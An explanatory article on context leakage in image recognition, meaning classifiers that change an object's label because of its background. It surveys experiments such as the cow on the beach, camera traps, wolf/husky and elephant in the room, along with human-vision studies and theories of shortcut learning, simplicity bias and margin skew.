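# Context leakage in object recognition: when irrelevant surroundings change a model's classification

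## How a scene can change what a model calls an object

Context leakage in object recognition occurs when a model changes its label for an object because the surroundings changed, even though the correct label stayed the same. For example, a model that correctly labels a cow on grass may call it something else on sand, or miss it altogether. Researchers usually call this background reliance, contextual bias or spurious correlation. "Leakage" here refers to scene information affecting the object's label, not to leaks of private data.

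Many later papers repeat the example of a cow on a beach from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The researchers ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial service that tags pictures and gives each tag a confidence score. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the top tag was "cow", at 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which names an animal. Another seaside photograph got "mammal" at 0.96, which is correct but less specific. The test is now dated and covered only one service. It is also only suggestive, because the photographs show different cows, and an animal's size or pose may have mattered as much as the sand.

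An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture, scores every label on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring one. It learns to do this from many photographs that people have labeled, rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model in small steps so that its answers match the labels more often. Each label applies to a whole photograph and does not mark which pixels belong to the object, so if most photographs labeled "cow" also contain grass, the model can use the grass as a clue just as well as the horns.

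Engineers normally test a trained model on photographs set aside at random from the same collection as its training data, which measures how well it does on similar photographs. Problems arise when the data in use differ from the training data, which is called a distribution shift. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of such a shift using camera traps, fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background is nearly the same in every picture from a given camera. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar.

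Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered both error rates, to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at the new sites. Perhaps the strip of scenery left inside the box misled the model. But context leakage is only one of many ways a distribution shift can do harm. A new site changes the lighting and the type and angle of the camera along with the background, and any of these may have contributed to the errors.

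### Three conditions for the failure

To isolate the scene, split the image in two. The object, or foreground, *o* is the pixels of the thing to be classified, and the background *b* is all the other pixels, including any other objects. The model turns the pair into a label, *f*(*o*, *b*). The failure then has three conditions:

1. Irrelevance: the correct label depends on *o* alone.
2. Sensitivity: the output changes when only *b* changes, so that *f*(*o*, *b*) differs from *f*(*o*, *b*′).
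3. Direction: the change goes the way that a correlation in the training data predicts.

Suppose the label changes from *y* to *y*′ when background *b*′ replaces *b*. The change is in the predicted direction if, in the training data, *b*′ favours *y*′ over *y* more strongly than *b* did, that is, if P(*b*′ | *y*′) / P(*b*′ | *y*) is larger than P(*b* | *y*′) / P(*b* | *y*). If camels in the training photographs mostly stood on sand and cows mostly on grass, a cow whose label changes to "camel" when sand replaces the grass meets all three conditions. If the label changes to "teapot" instead, the output is unstable, but this is no evidence that the model has learned a link between sand and camels. The distinction matters in practice because photographs of cows on sand may remove a learned link between sand and camels, but may do nothing for a model that misclassifies a pasted cow because of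 its cut edges. Experimenters often swap backgrounds by pasting, for instance in the ImageNet-9 test described under "Swapping the background behind a fixed object".

A core feature, such as the shape of a cow, determines the correct label wherever the object appears. A spurious feature, such as the grass behind cows, predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features, so it works on data like the training data but fails when the correlation changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where they argued that many failures of machine learning were symptoms of this one problem.

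In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had been sorting the pictures by position. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The experimenters had shape in mind, but nothing in the pictures favoured it, and they concede that which rule counts as the intended one "is clearly in the eye of the beholder". The design of the model also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image,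 could not have used position to tell the shapes apart.

Spurious features alone can lead a model to report an object that isn't there. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that described a lush, hilly, empty landscape as a "herd of grazing sheep". The same paper describes a similar failure in medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had become very good at recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token that one hospital system placed on its scans. Because some hospitals have far more pneumonia patients than others, the classifier could make a reasonable guess from the hospital alone.

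### The husky and the elephant

Two early demonstrations still turn up in most introductions to the subject, and the three conditions help to sort out what each one established.

The older of them is a classifier for wolves and huskies in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The experimenters deliberately made it depend on the background, though the story is often retold as an accident. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" where there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" elsewhere, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Sensitivity and direction both hold because the experimenters arranged for them to. The case proves that a classifier can rely entirely on the background,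 but it cannot show how often ordinary training leads to this.

The experimenters wanted a bad classifier because they were studying how people judge one. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw explanations that marked the parts of each picture that led to the prediction. Afterwards, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

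People without that training may not object even when they can see the evidence. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each judgement came with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five repeated the original picture's background, that suggested the AI was using the background, which had no bearing on the danger. An introductory video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about robustness. They still gave almost the same ratings whether the background repeated or varied (55.0 and 53.6 out of 100), a difference too small to be reliable. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred variation, while 14 preferred the repeated background.

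In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many different positions into another, of a living room. They ran an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the things in an image and labels each box, on the results. The detector missed the elephant at some positions and labeled it a chair at one. It also failed to detect a cup and a book that it had found before, and changed a chair's label to couch. Across 29 pictures with pasted objects, the detection of at least one original object changed at about 21% of the positions, by a fairly loose criterion. The share was 4.5% where the pasted object covered none of the original objects.

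These results clearly show that the model's labels are sensitive to the scene, but it is much less clear that the scene pushes them towards objects that usually appear there. Labelling an elephant in a living room as a chair fits what the training photographs would predict, but the label also changed as the elephant was moved around the same room. Rosenfeld and colleagues list several causes besides learned context. The pasted object hides parts of others, its outline has abrupt edges of a kind that natural photographs lack, and small shifts in position can disrupt how such networks summarise neighbouring pixels. They also saw similar errors when they copied objects to a second position within the same photograph, which added nothing foreign to the scene.

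One of their smaller experiments distinguishes instability from shortcuts more clearly than the elephant experiment does. A detector had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, and the label stayed the same when they blanked everything outside the box around the cat. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the detector correctly labelled it "cat". Then they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". The pixels around the cat affected the output, but no correlation between scenes and animals explains how, because random noise is no more typical of dogs than of cats in photographs.

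### When the surroundings are good evidence

The scene can still help a model recognize an object. A small dark shape is probably a computer mouse if it is beside a keyboard, but probably not if it is in a barn. Earlier recognition systems encoded such knowledge explicitly. The system that Choi, Torralba and Willsky describe in *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects* used statistics on which objects occur together and which rest on which, so a table became more credible if the system had also found a floor under it. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling frequent pairings of object and background "spurious" because the term ignores what context contributes to recognition.

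An object's surroundings can improve or worsen classification by CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to text. In one reported example, CLIP labeled a tight crop around a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labeled the full picture "car" with 80%. In another, it labeled a crop of an apple "apple" with 99% confidence, but labeled the full picture "tennis ball" with 89%. Removing the background from both pictures would therefore correct the apple's label but cause CLIP to misclassify the car.

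How much weight the background deserves has an exact answer in simple cases. Suppose the only possible labels are cow and camel, and suppose that *o* and *b* are independent given the class, so that among cows the look of the animal tells nothing about where it stands, and likewise among camels. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of cow against camel as a product of three ratios, or, after taking logarithms, as a sum:

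log [P(cow | *o*, *b*) / P(camel | *o*, *b*)] = log [P(*o* | cow) / P(*o* | camel)] + log [P(*b* | cow) / P(*b* | camel)] + log [P(cow) / P(camel)]

The first term on the right is the object evidence, the second is the background evidence, and the last is the prior, which reflects how common each animal is overall.

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, so the prior term is zero. A blurred picture shows an animal whose pixels are five times as likely to come from a cow as from a camel. The animal stands on sand, which appears behind 10% of the cows and 90% of the camels in the training data. In natural logarithms, the object adds 1.61 and the sand subtracts 2.20, for a total of −0.59. The odds of cow to camel are therefore 5 to 9, so the probability of cow is about 0.36 and the best answer is "camel". The best answer changes to "cow" when the object evidence is stronger than 9 to 1.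 For example, a sharper picture with object evidence of 100 to 1 gives odds of 100 to 9 and a probability of cow of about 0.92.

The probability of 0.36 is correct for the training data, where 36% of photographs with that much object evidence and sand behind the animal show cows. In a region where cows and camels are equally likely to stand on sand, the background term should be zero, and the correct probability is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that still subtracts 2.20 for sand gives 0.36 there too. The same rule applied to the same photograph is now wrong because the relative frequency of cows and camels on sand has changed.

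The effect on accuracy depends on which photographs are counted. Suppose the evidence from each animal is exactly 5 to 1, so that it points to the right species in five photographs out of six, and suppose every background is either grass or sand. Background evidence of 9 to 1 then outweighs the evidence from the animal whenever the two disagree, so the best rule for the training data is simply "grass means cow, sand means camel".

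| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy, object and background | Accuracy, object alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (majority) | 45% | 100% | 83% |
| Camel on sand (majority) | 45% | 100% | 83% |
| Cow on sand (minority) | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| Camel on grass (minority) | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| All photographs | 100% | 90% | 83% |

Majority groups are the training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and minority groups are the rarer ones in which it does not. On an ordinary test with photographs from the same source, the rule that uses the background scores 90% and the rule that uses the object scores 83%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and background the model handles worst. By that measure, the background rule scores 0% and the object rule scores 83%. If each background appeared equally often behind each animal, the background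 rule would score 50%, the same as guessing, and the object rule would still score 83%.

The zeros appear because the example gives the animal in every photograph the same weak evidence. If every animal gave evidence of 100 to 1, that evidence would outweigh the background whenever the two disagreed, and both rules would be right about 99% of the time in all four groups. So a strong correlation in the data produces the failure only when the model also finds the object hard enough to recognize that the background can outweigh it. Because the background can help a model that recognizes the object poorly, some of the approaches described under "Methods that reduce dependence on the background" try to keep the scene as evidence for the cases where it helps.

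The independence assumption is less plausible for real photographs. People may photograph cows on beaches from farther away than cows in fields, and bright sand changes the colour of the light on an animal's flank. *o* and *b* then share some information, and a model that adds the two terms counts that information twice.

The arithmetic also shows a limit of the irrelevance condition. The surroundings are clearly irrelevant when the object's pixels are enough to identify it, as they are for a large, sharp cow, but a smear of a dozen brown pixels is not enough. An experimenter who pastes that smear onto sand knows that it came from a cow, but the image does not contain that information, so a shift towards "camel" may be a sound inference from the available evidence. Small, blurred or half-hidden objects are therefore poor test cases for showing that a model relies on a shortcut.

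### Context in human vision

People also use scenes to recognize objects, and psychologists were measuring how much they do so long before anyone trained a deep network. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations between objects and their setting are enough to distinguish a coherent scene from a jumble, and used a fire hydrant to illustrate how each can be violated. A hydrant floating in the air violates support, and one with the building behind it showing through violates interposition. A hydrant in a kitchen violates probability, one on top of a mailbox violates position, and one larger than a building violates size. The cow on the beach violates probability, and most machine tests examine only that relation.

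In their main experiment, 96 students read the name of an object, saw a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then saw a dot where an object had been. They had to say whether it was the named object. When the named object was there and in a normal place, they missed it 24.9% of the time. When it violated one or more of the relations, they missed it 45.0% of the time, and more violations generally led to more misses. Interposition was the only relation whose violation did not make the object harder to detect. Violations also did not affect the detection of normal objects elsewhere in the drawing. For example, a hydrant on the pavement was as easy to detect with a sofa floating over the street as without one. The detector tested on the living room image, in contrast, stopped detecting cups and books correctly when an elephant was added.

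However, this result could reflect guessing. Someone who has just read "fire hydrant" and then glimpses a kitchen may answer "no" without having made out anything at the dot. Biederman and colleagues considered this and pointed out that false alarms also rose slightly with violations, which a mere tendency to say "no" would not produce. Hollingworth (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, reproduced the original advantage for objects that fit their scene, but found that it disappeared under a procedure that controlled for such guessing. When the object's name came after the picture instead of before it, one experiment found no effect and another found an advantage for objects that did not fit.

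The effect has since reappeared in studies that let people name the object freely. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) reviews these studies, in which people name objects more accurately in a fitting scene. In the paper's own experiments, people reported finer details, such as how far open a laptop had been. The neutral comparison was two scenes laid over each other. In the pooled data from 116 people, a fitting scene gave no improvement over the neutral one, but an ill-fitting scene increased errors. The increase was reliable but tiny, with the type of scene accounting for about 0.2% of the variation in errors. The wrong surroundings therefore disturb human vision only slightly when people look briefly at a clearly visible object.

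Surroundings help people more when the object is hard to see. In *Exploring Tiny Images*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen asked 11 people to identify parts of photographs from a list of 21 labels. At the original size of about 320 pixels across, people were right 96% of the time from the object alone, and seeing the rest of the photograph added 2 points. When the photographs were shrunk to 32 pixels, accuracy from the object alone fell to 66%. People who saw only the surroundings, with the object blanked out, were right 67% of the time, and people who saw everything reached 89%. The 67% is probably a little too high, because the outline of the blanked area still showed the object's rough shape.

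A larger study, *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019), supports the same conclusion. It included ten online experiments with 80 people in each. In most of them, people saw a photograph for a fifth of a second and named the object in one word of their own choice. When the object was smallest, about one degree of the visual field across, people were right 14% of the time if they saw little more than the object, and 4.7 times as often if they saw the full scene. For the largest objects, about eight degrees across, they were right 1.1 times as often with the full scene. A fairly blurred scene helped as much as a sharp one.

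We would expect these proportions from the log-odds sum. A large, sharp object contributes a term so big that the background hardly changes the total, while a tiny object contributes so little that the background can determine the result. Machines can show the same pattern. The recognition system that Parikh and colleagues built for comparison gained 3 points from context on full-size pictures and 13 on tiny ones. People use the background as a model does, but they recognize the object itself so well that they seldom have to depend on it.

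Direct comparisons of people and models are rarer and harder to interpret. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) used a 3D simulator to build household scenes that could separately violate gravity, the usual groupings of objects, and their relative sizes. It measured human performance as a benchmark, and a model designed to combine object and scene information matched it. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that both people and models did worse on full scenes than on isolated objects, and that the models' performance fell further. However, a full scene is harder both because its surroundings may be misleading and because the viewer must work out which of several objects to name.

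## Why training makes a classifier depend on the background

In the earlier example with cows and camels, the background decided the label because the animal's pixels gave only weak evidence. This explains errors on small or blurred animals, but not on large, sharp ones, which can be identified by shape. Trained networks use the grass even though a classifier that used shape alone would label every training photograph of a large, sharp animal correctly, leaving no errors for the grass to reduce.

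Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, tried to explain why classifiers depend on the background by studying tasks that give them no obvious reason to use it. These tasks meet five conditions. The object's appearance fully determines the label, and its distribution is the same in training and in use. Among objects with the same label, the background is independent of the object's appearance. The background takes only two values during training, such as grass and sand. The classifier receives the object and the background as separate inputs, so it does not have to learn to separate them.

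A classifier can learn to depend on the background even when the object alone is enough to classify every training image. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images. They passed the pixels through a fixed random layer so that a flat boundary could separate the two classes using the digits alone, then added one extra number to represent the background colour. This number matched the correct label more often than not in training, but always matched the wrong label in the test. Test accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation in the training data.

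### Four points on which the classifier succeeds

The explanation relies on two quantities, margin and norm. Consider a classifier that sees one number for the object, *o*, and one for the background, *b*. Let *o* be positive for cows and negative for camels, and let *b* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*ₒ*o* + *w*_b*b*

A positive score means "cow" and a negative score means "camel". The margin of an example is its score, with the sign reversed if the animal is a camel. A positive margin means the classification is correct, and a larger positive margin means the score would have to change more to reverse it. The norm is the overall size of the weights, √(*w*ₒ² + *w*_b²).

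Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any answer, so margins are only comparable between classifiers if the scale is fixed. The usual convention is to require a margin of at least 1 on every training example. The classifier that meets this requirement with the smallest norm is called the max-margin classifier, and its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts the weights in steps that reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the training labels. If a flat boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on a linear classifier with the most common classification losses approaches the max-margin classifier when run for long enough.

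Now let every cow have *o* = 1 and every camel *o* = −1. Cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass are then the only four distinct points in the training data. A margin of 1 requires *w*ₒ + *w*_b ≥ 1 for cows on grass and *w*ₒ − *w*_b ≥ 1 for cows on sand. Adding the two gives *w*ₒ ≥ 1, so the smallest norm comes from *w*ₒ = 1 and *w*_b = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight, even if only one cow in a thousand stands on sand. This example has the same four groups as the cow and camel photographs but does not reproduce the failure, so the failure must depend on something else about real data.

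### Geometric skew

Some real cows are harder to recognize than others. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to larger and larger sets of digits, without any background feature, the norm kept growing. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples, but they treated the growth as an observation and did not explain it. Because the norm grows with the number of examples, a classifier can fit the few minority examples with a much smaller norm than it needs to fit all the data from the object alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew.

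Suppose we change the four points so that the training data contain many cows on grass, the hardest to recognize having *o* = 1, but only a few cows on sand, all easy ones with *o* = 3. Camels mirror the cows. Using the object alone still requires *w*ₒ = 1, for a norm of 1. But *w*ₒ = 0.5 and *w*_b = 0.5 also give every training example a margin of at least 1, because the hardest cow on grass scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the cows on sand score 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. These weights have a norm of only 0.71 and define the max-margin classifier. It classifies every training example correctly, but a cow on sand with *o* = 1 scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and any harder cow on sand is classified as a camel.

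The general result bounds the background weight for every task that meets the five conditions. Let *r* be the norm needed to fit the minority examples from the object alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all examples that way. With background values of +1 and −1, the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*_b ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. Replacing a favourable background with an unfavourable one then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If *r* is 0.9, the background weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose between these values, and at *r* = 0.3 they allow anything from no dependence to a weight of 2.3. As the correlation in the training data approaches 100%, the minority shrinks, *r* falls towards zero, and the classifier cannot avoid depending on the background.

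The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found failures in deep networks that fit the same reasoning. They added a coloured line to the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made its colour correlate with the class during training. When the correlation changed, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, fell by about 10% or more. In another experiment, they tinted most of the training photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, accuracy fell by 20% or more. They traced this failure to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Someone checking the training data for suspicious backgrounds would probably have missed this correlation.

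### Statistical skew

Gradient descent always stops after a finite number of steps, which creates a second problem. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier on the original four points, where the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Even after long training, the trained classifier still gave the background some weight, and this weight was larger when the background and label were more strongly correlated in the training data.

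The dependence on the background arises in the first training steps, when every example has roughly the same loss and affects the weights equally. Every example increases the object weight. Majority examples also increase the background weight, while minority examples decrease it, so if a share *p* of the examples belongs to the majority, the net change in the background weight is proportional to 2*p* − 1. With *p* = 0.9, the background weight initially grows 0.8 times as fast as the object weight.

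What happens next is easy to calculate if the loss for each example is *e* to the power of minus its margin. The background weight stops growing when the pulls from the majority and the minority balance:

*p* *e*^(−*w*_b) = (1 − *p*) *e*^(*w*_b), which gives *w*_b = ½ ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

For *p* = 0.9 this limit is 1.10. The object weight has no limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of training time, because its growth lowers the loss and makes the steps smaller. The background weight is a fifth of the object weight after about 400 units of time, and a tenth after about 98,000. Nagarajan and colleagues proved more generally that in easy tasks without a geometric skew, the influence of the background relative to the object shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, multiplied by a factor that is zero when there is no correlation and rises with the correlation's strength.

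The classifier still gets all four points right despite this leftover weight, because the object weight is always larger. The leftover weight can cause errors when the background is stronger in use than it was in training, or when the object is weaker. If the background weight is one fifth of the object weight, a background more than five times as strong as in training would reverse the answer.

To separate this statistical skew from the geometric one, the experimenters built a balanced training set with two versions of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still depended more on the spurious feature, both on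 digits and on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version used only 5,000 distinct images, which kept overall accuracy low.

Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers do not use the background in easy tasks that have neither skew. The two skews therefore seem to account for every failure in this narrow class of tasks. Photographs break several of the five conditions, and each broken condition allows other failures.

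### Simplicity bias

In photographs, the background can be easier for a classifier to use than the object. A patch of green takes little computation to detect, while recognising the shape of a cow requires relating many distant pixels. Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions when they can. This simplicity bias probably helps them work well on new data in general, but it favours relying on the background when that is the simpler feature.

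The best-known demonstration is a set of collages that Shah and colleagues made in 2020, which Yunis (2026) describes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Each collage joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half determined the label. The networks used only the digit, and replacing a car with a truck did not change their predictions. Larger networks, ensembles and standard regularization (restrictions meant to stop a model from fitting accidents of its training data) did not change this. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the training data marked either feature as the intended one. The collages also show that a network can ignore a feature that fully predicts the label if an easier one is available.

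Many researchers attributed this bias to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each training step from a small batch of examples. Later work suggests that much of it comes from the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the fixed curve that a network applies to the output of each of its units. The usual choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The team replaced the ReLU with a curve made of short straight segments. They then repeatedly trained a new network with the curve, measured its performance on separate validation data, and adjusted the curve.

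On collages with ten classes, a ReLU network used only the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Networks trained on the same ambiguous collages used the photographs more when their activation function was optimized for photographs, and the digits more when it was optimized for digits. However, the experimenters chose the activation function for photographs using validation data in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had already used information about which feature was the right one. Accuracy on the photographs also stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous data, and with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. The training process therefore still matters, even if it is not the only source of the bias.

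Teney and colleagues also ran the search on ordinary image classification, where it gained almost nothing. When they started from a ReLU, the best curve closely resembled a smooth variant of the ReLU that engineers already use. The networks were small, but the result suggests that removing the simplicity bias would be a poor general solution, because the bias suits ordinary image classification.

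Yunis tried to stop networks from relying on the simple feature without specifying which feature that was. He trained a small network on the two-class collages, found the three input directions to which each layer's weights responded most strongly, and prevented the next network from using them. He repeated this, blocking more directions each round. In the first round, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced errors above 70%. Error on ordinary collages also rose, because the later networks could no longer rely on the digits and used the vehicles less reliably.

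The method did not work on larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten image classifiers and measured how useful their internal features were for a related task. Groups trained with blocked directions reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. He suspects that the larger networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form that technically avoided the blocked directions.

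"Simple" has been a loose word so far, and some definitions risk being circular, since a feature may count as simple only because networks learn it first. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give it a meaning that a researcher can check before training. A background is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when photographs differ mainly in how blue they are overall. To measure dependence, they keep a photograph's background but exchange its object for an unrelated one, *o*′, and calculate

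*C* = Cov(*f*(*o*′, *b*), label of the original object)

If *C* is positive, the model's output still follows the original label, and only the background can be responsible. In a test on boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, *C* fell when the variation in the backgrounds was evened out so that no direction dominated.

The theory concerns linear regression, which predicts a number, with a ridge penalty, a common term in the loss that discourages large weights. With no penalty and enough data, *C* is zero on average. A penalty favors predicting partly from a simple background, because a small weight on a direction that varies a lot has a large effect on the prediction. Under certain conditions, including plentiful data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data falls where *C* is positive and still rising. An engineer who tunes the penalty for ordinary accuracy will therefore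 tend to get a model that depends partly on the background.

Large networks depend on the background even without an explicit penalty. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli studied a network with a very wide layer of fixed random weights, in which only the output weights are trained. They proved that, even with no penalty added, this network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty. The size of the hidden penalty depends on the activation function. In their simulations, a common S-shaped activation function produced clear dependence on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear one produced almost none. Teney and colleagues likewise concluded that the activation function influences which features a network uses.

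### Learning a linear background before an XOR signal

These results do not show how the simple feature suppresses the harder one step by step. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the whole process in a small network that learns its own features. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

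label = −*x*₁*x*₂

The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, much as a single brown pixel is little help in recognizing a cow, so a network has to combine them. The third number, *x*₃, represents the background. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, the minority share λ. The remaining *d* − 3 numbers are random noise.

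The network has one hidden layer of *n* units and computes

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ⱼ max(0, *w*ⱼ · *x*)

where *w*ⱼ contains the input weights of unit *j* and *a*ⱼ is its output weight. SGD trains both sets of weights together, with fresh examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the process into three phases:

1. In phase Ia, which is very short, each unit's weight on *x*₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on, every unit that responds to *x*₃ pushes the output in the direction that *x*₃ indicates.
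2. In phase Ib, the background weights grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR signal also grow by a constant proportion at each step, but the background receives an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √*d*, and so gets far ahead. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the sign of *x*₃ on nearly all inputs.
3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The network now classifies majority examples with a large margin, so they produce little loss and little further change. The background weights grow more slowly, and the growth of the XOR signal becomes exponentially small.

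The suppression in phase II happens because once the network can use the background to classify the majority examples correctly, their loss is almost zero, and the network learns almost nothing more from them through SGD. These examples contain the same signal as the minority examples, so they could otherwise have taught the network the XOR rule too.

The main theorem describes the network at a point in phase II, after a number of steps proportional to log *d* divided by the step size, or slightly fewer for some starting weights. With high probability, accuracy on the majority approaches 1 and accuracy on the minority approaches 0 as *d* grows. Earlier work showed that a similar network can learn XOR in about this many steps when there is no spurious feature, so the failure is due to the background rather than too little training. The theorem does not rule out the network learning the signal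 later.

The theorem also requires the minority share λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it must shrink to zero as the inputs get longer. This is a severe limitation, because a collection of photographs can have a constant minority share, such as 5% of cows standing on sand. Only phase II needs the condition, and the model still quickly comes to depend on the background early in training when the minority share is constant.

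For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network can recover. The background weights stop growing when the margin they produce reaches

γ* = ln[(1 − λ)/λ]

With λ = 0.1 this is 2.20, the same as the log-odds for sand in the cow and camel example. Beyond that point the few minority examples, which the network gets badly wrong, outweigh the many majority examples and push the background weights down again. In simulations with *d* = 100 and a large enough minority share, several of the ten units learned to use the XOR signal after about 500 steps. The network could then classify both groups correctly, but other units still used the background.

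A calculation for a single idealized unit suggests that the signal takes longer to overtake the background when the minority is smaller. Once the background has reached its balance, the signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. If the signal starts at 0.01, it overtakes the background after about 13 units of rescaled time for a minority of 10%, 59 for 1%, and 404 for 0.1%. These figures are not forecasts for a real network. In one simulation of a full ten-unit network with a 10% minority, the signal remained heavily suppressed in phase II.

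The split of object and background features into separate units is relevant to last-layer retraining, which assumes that a network has learned the object's features but gives them too little weight. Networks learn the background early in training, which supports the assumption behind Just Train Twice. That method uses an early model's errors to find minority examples, in which the object appears against an unusual background.

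### When more data helps and when it hurts

If minority examples eventually correct the network, collecting more data should help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this is true. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts poorly:

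total bits = *L* + *N* × *D*

The total description length is *L* + *ND*, where *L* is the length of the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per label. A simple rule has a small *L*, and an accurate one has a small *D*. The simple rule gives the shorter description when there is little data, but as *N* grows, *ND* becomes the larger term and the accurate rule gives the shorter description.

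Suppose a background rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right for 90% of the training photographs, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits and is always right. Recording the background rule's errors takes another 0.47 bits per photograph, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description only above about 10,600 photographs. If the background rule is right 99% of the time, its errors take only 0.08 bits per photograph, and the threshold rises to about 61,000. The lengths are invented, but they show why a strong correlation can keep a model relying on a shortcut even when the training set is fairly large.

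More data can also make a model rely more on the background. Suppose the object does not determine every label, and a complicated detail of the scene reveals where the photograph came from and therefore which labels are likely. With a moderate amount of data, the rule for using this detail is too long to justify the improvement in predictions. With enough data, the improvement outweighs the rule's length, and the model replaces a rule that works everywhere with one that works only on photographs from familiar sources. A model may therefore rely mostly on the object only when the dataset is neither too small nor too large.

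To test both predictions, Marty and colleagues used coloured handwritten digits. Colour was the simple shortcut, and the complicated one was a small watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of patterns that the network had to memorize. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks changed from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. When colour was less reliable, the networks changed from colour to shape on smaller datasets. When there were more watermark patterns, they needed larger datasets to change from shape to watermark. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

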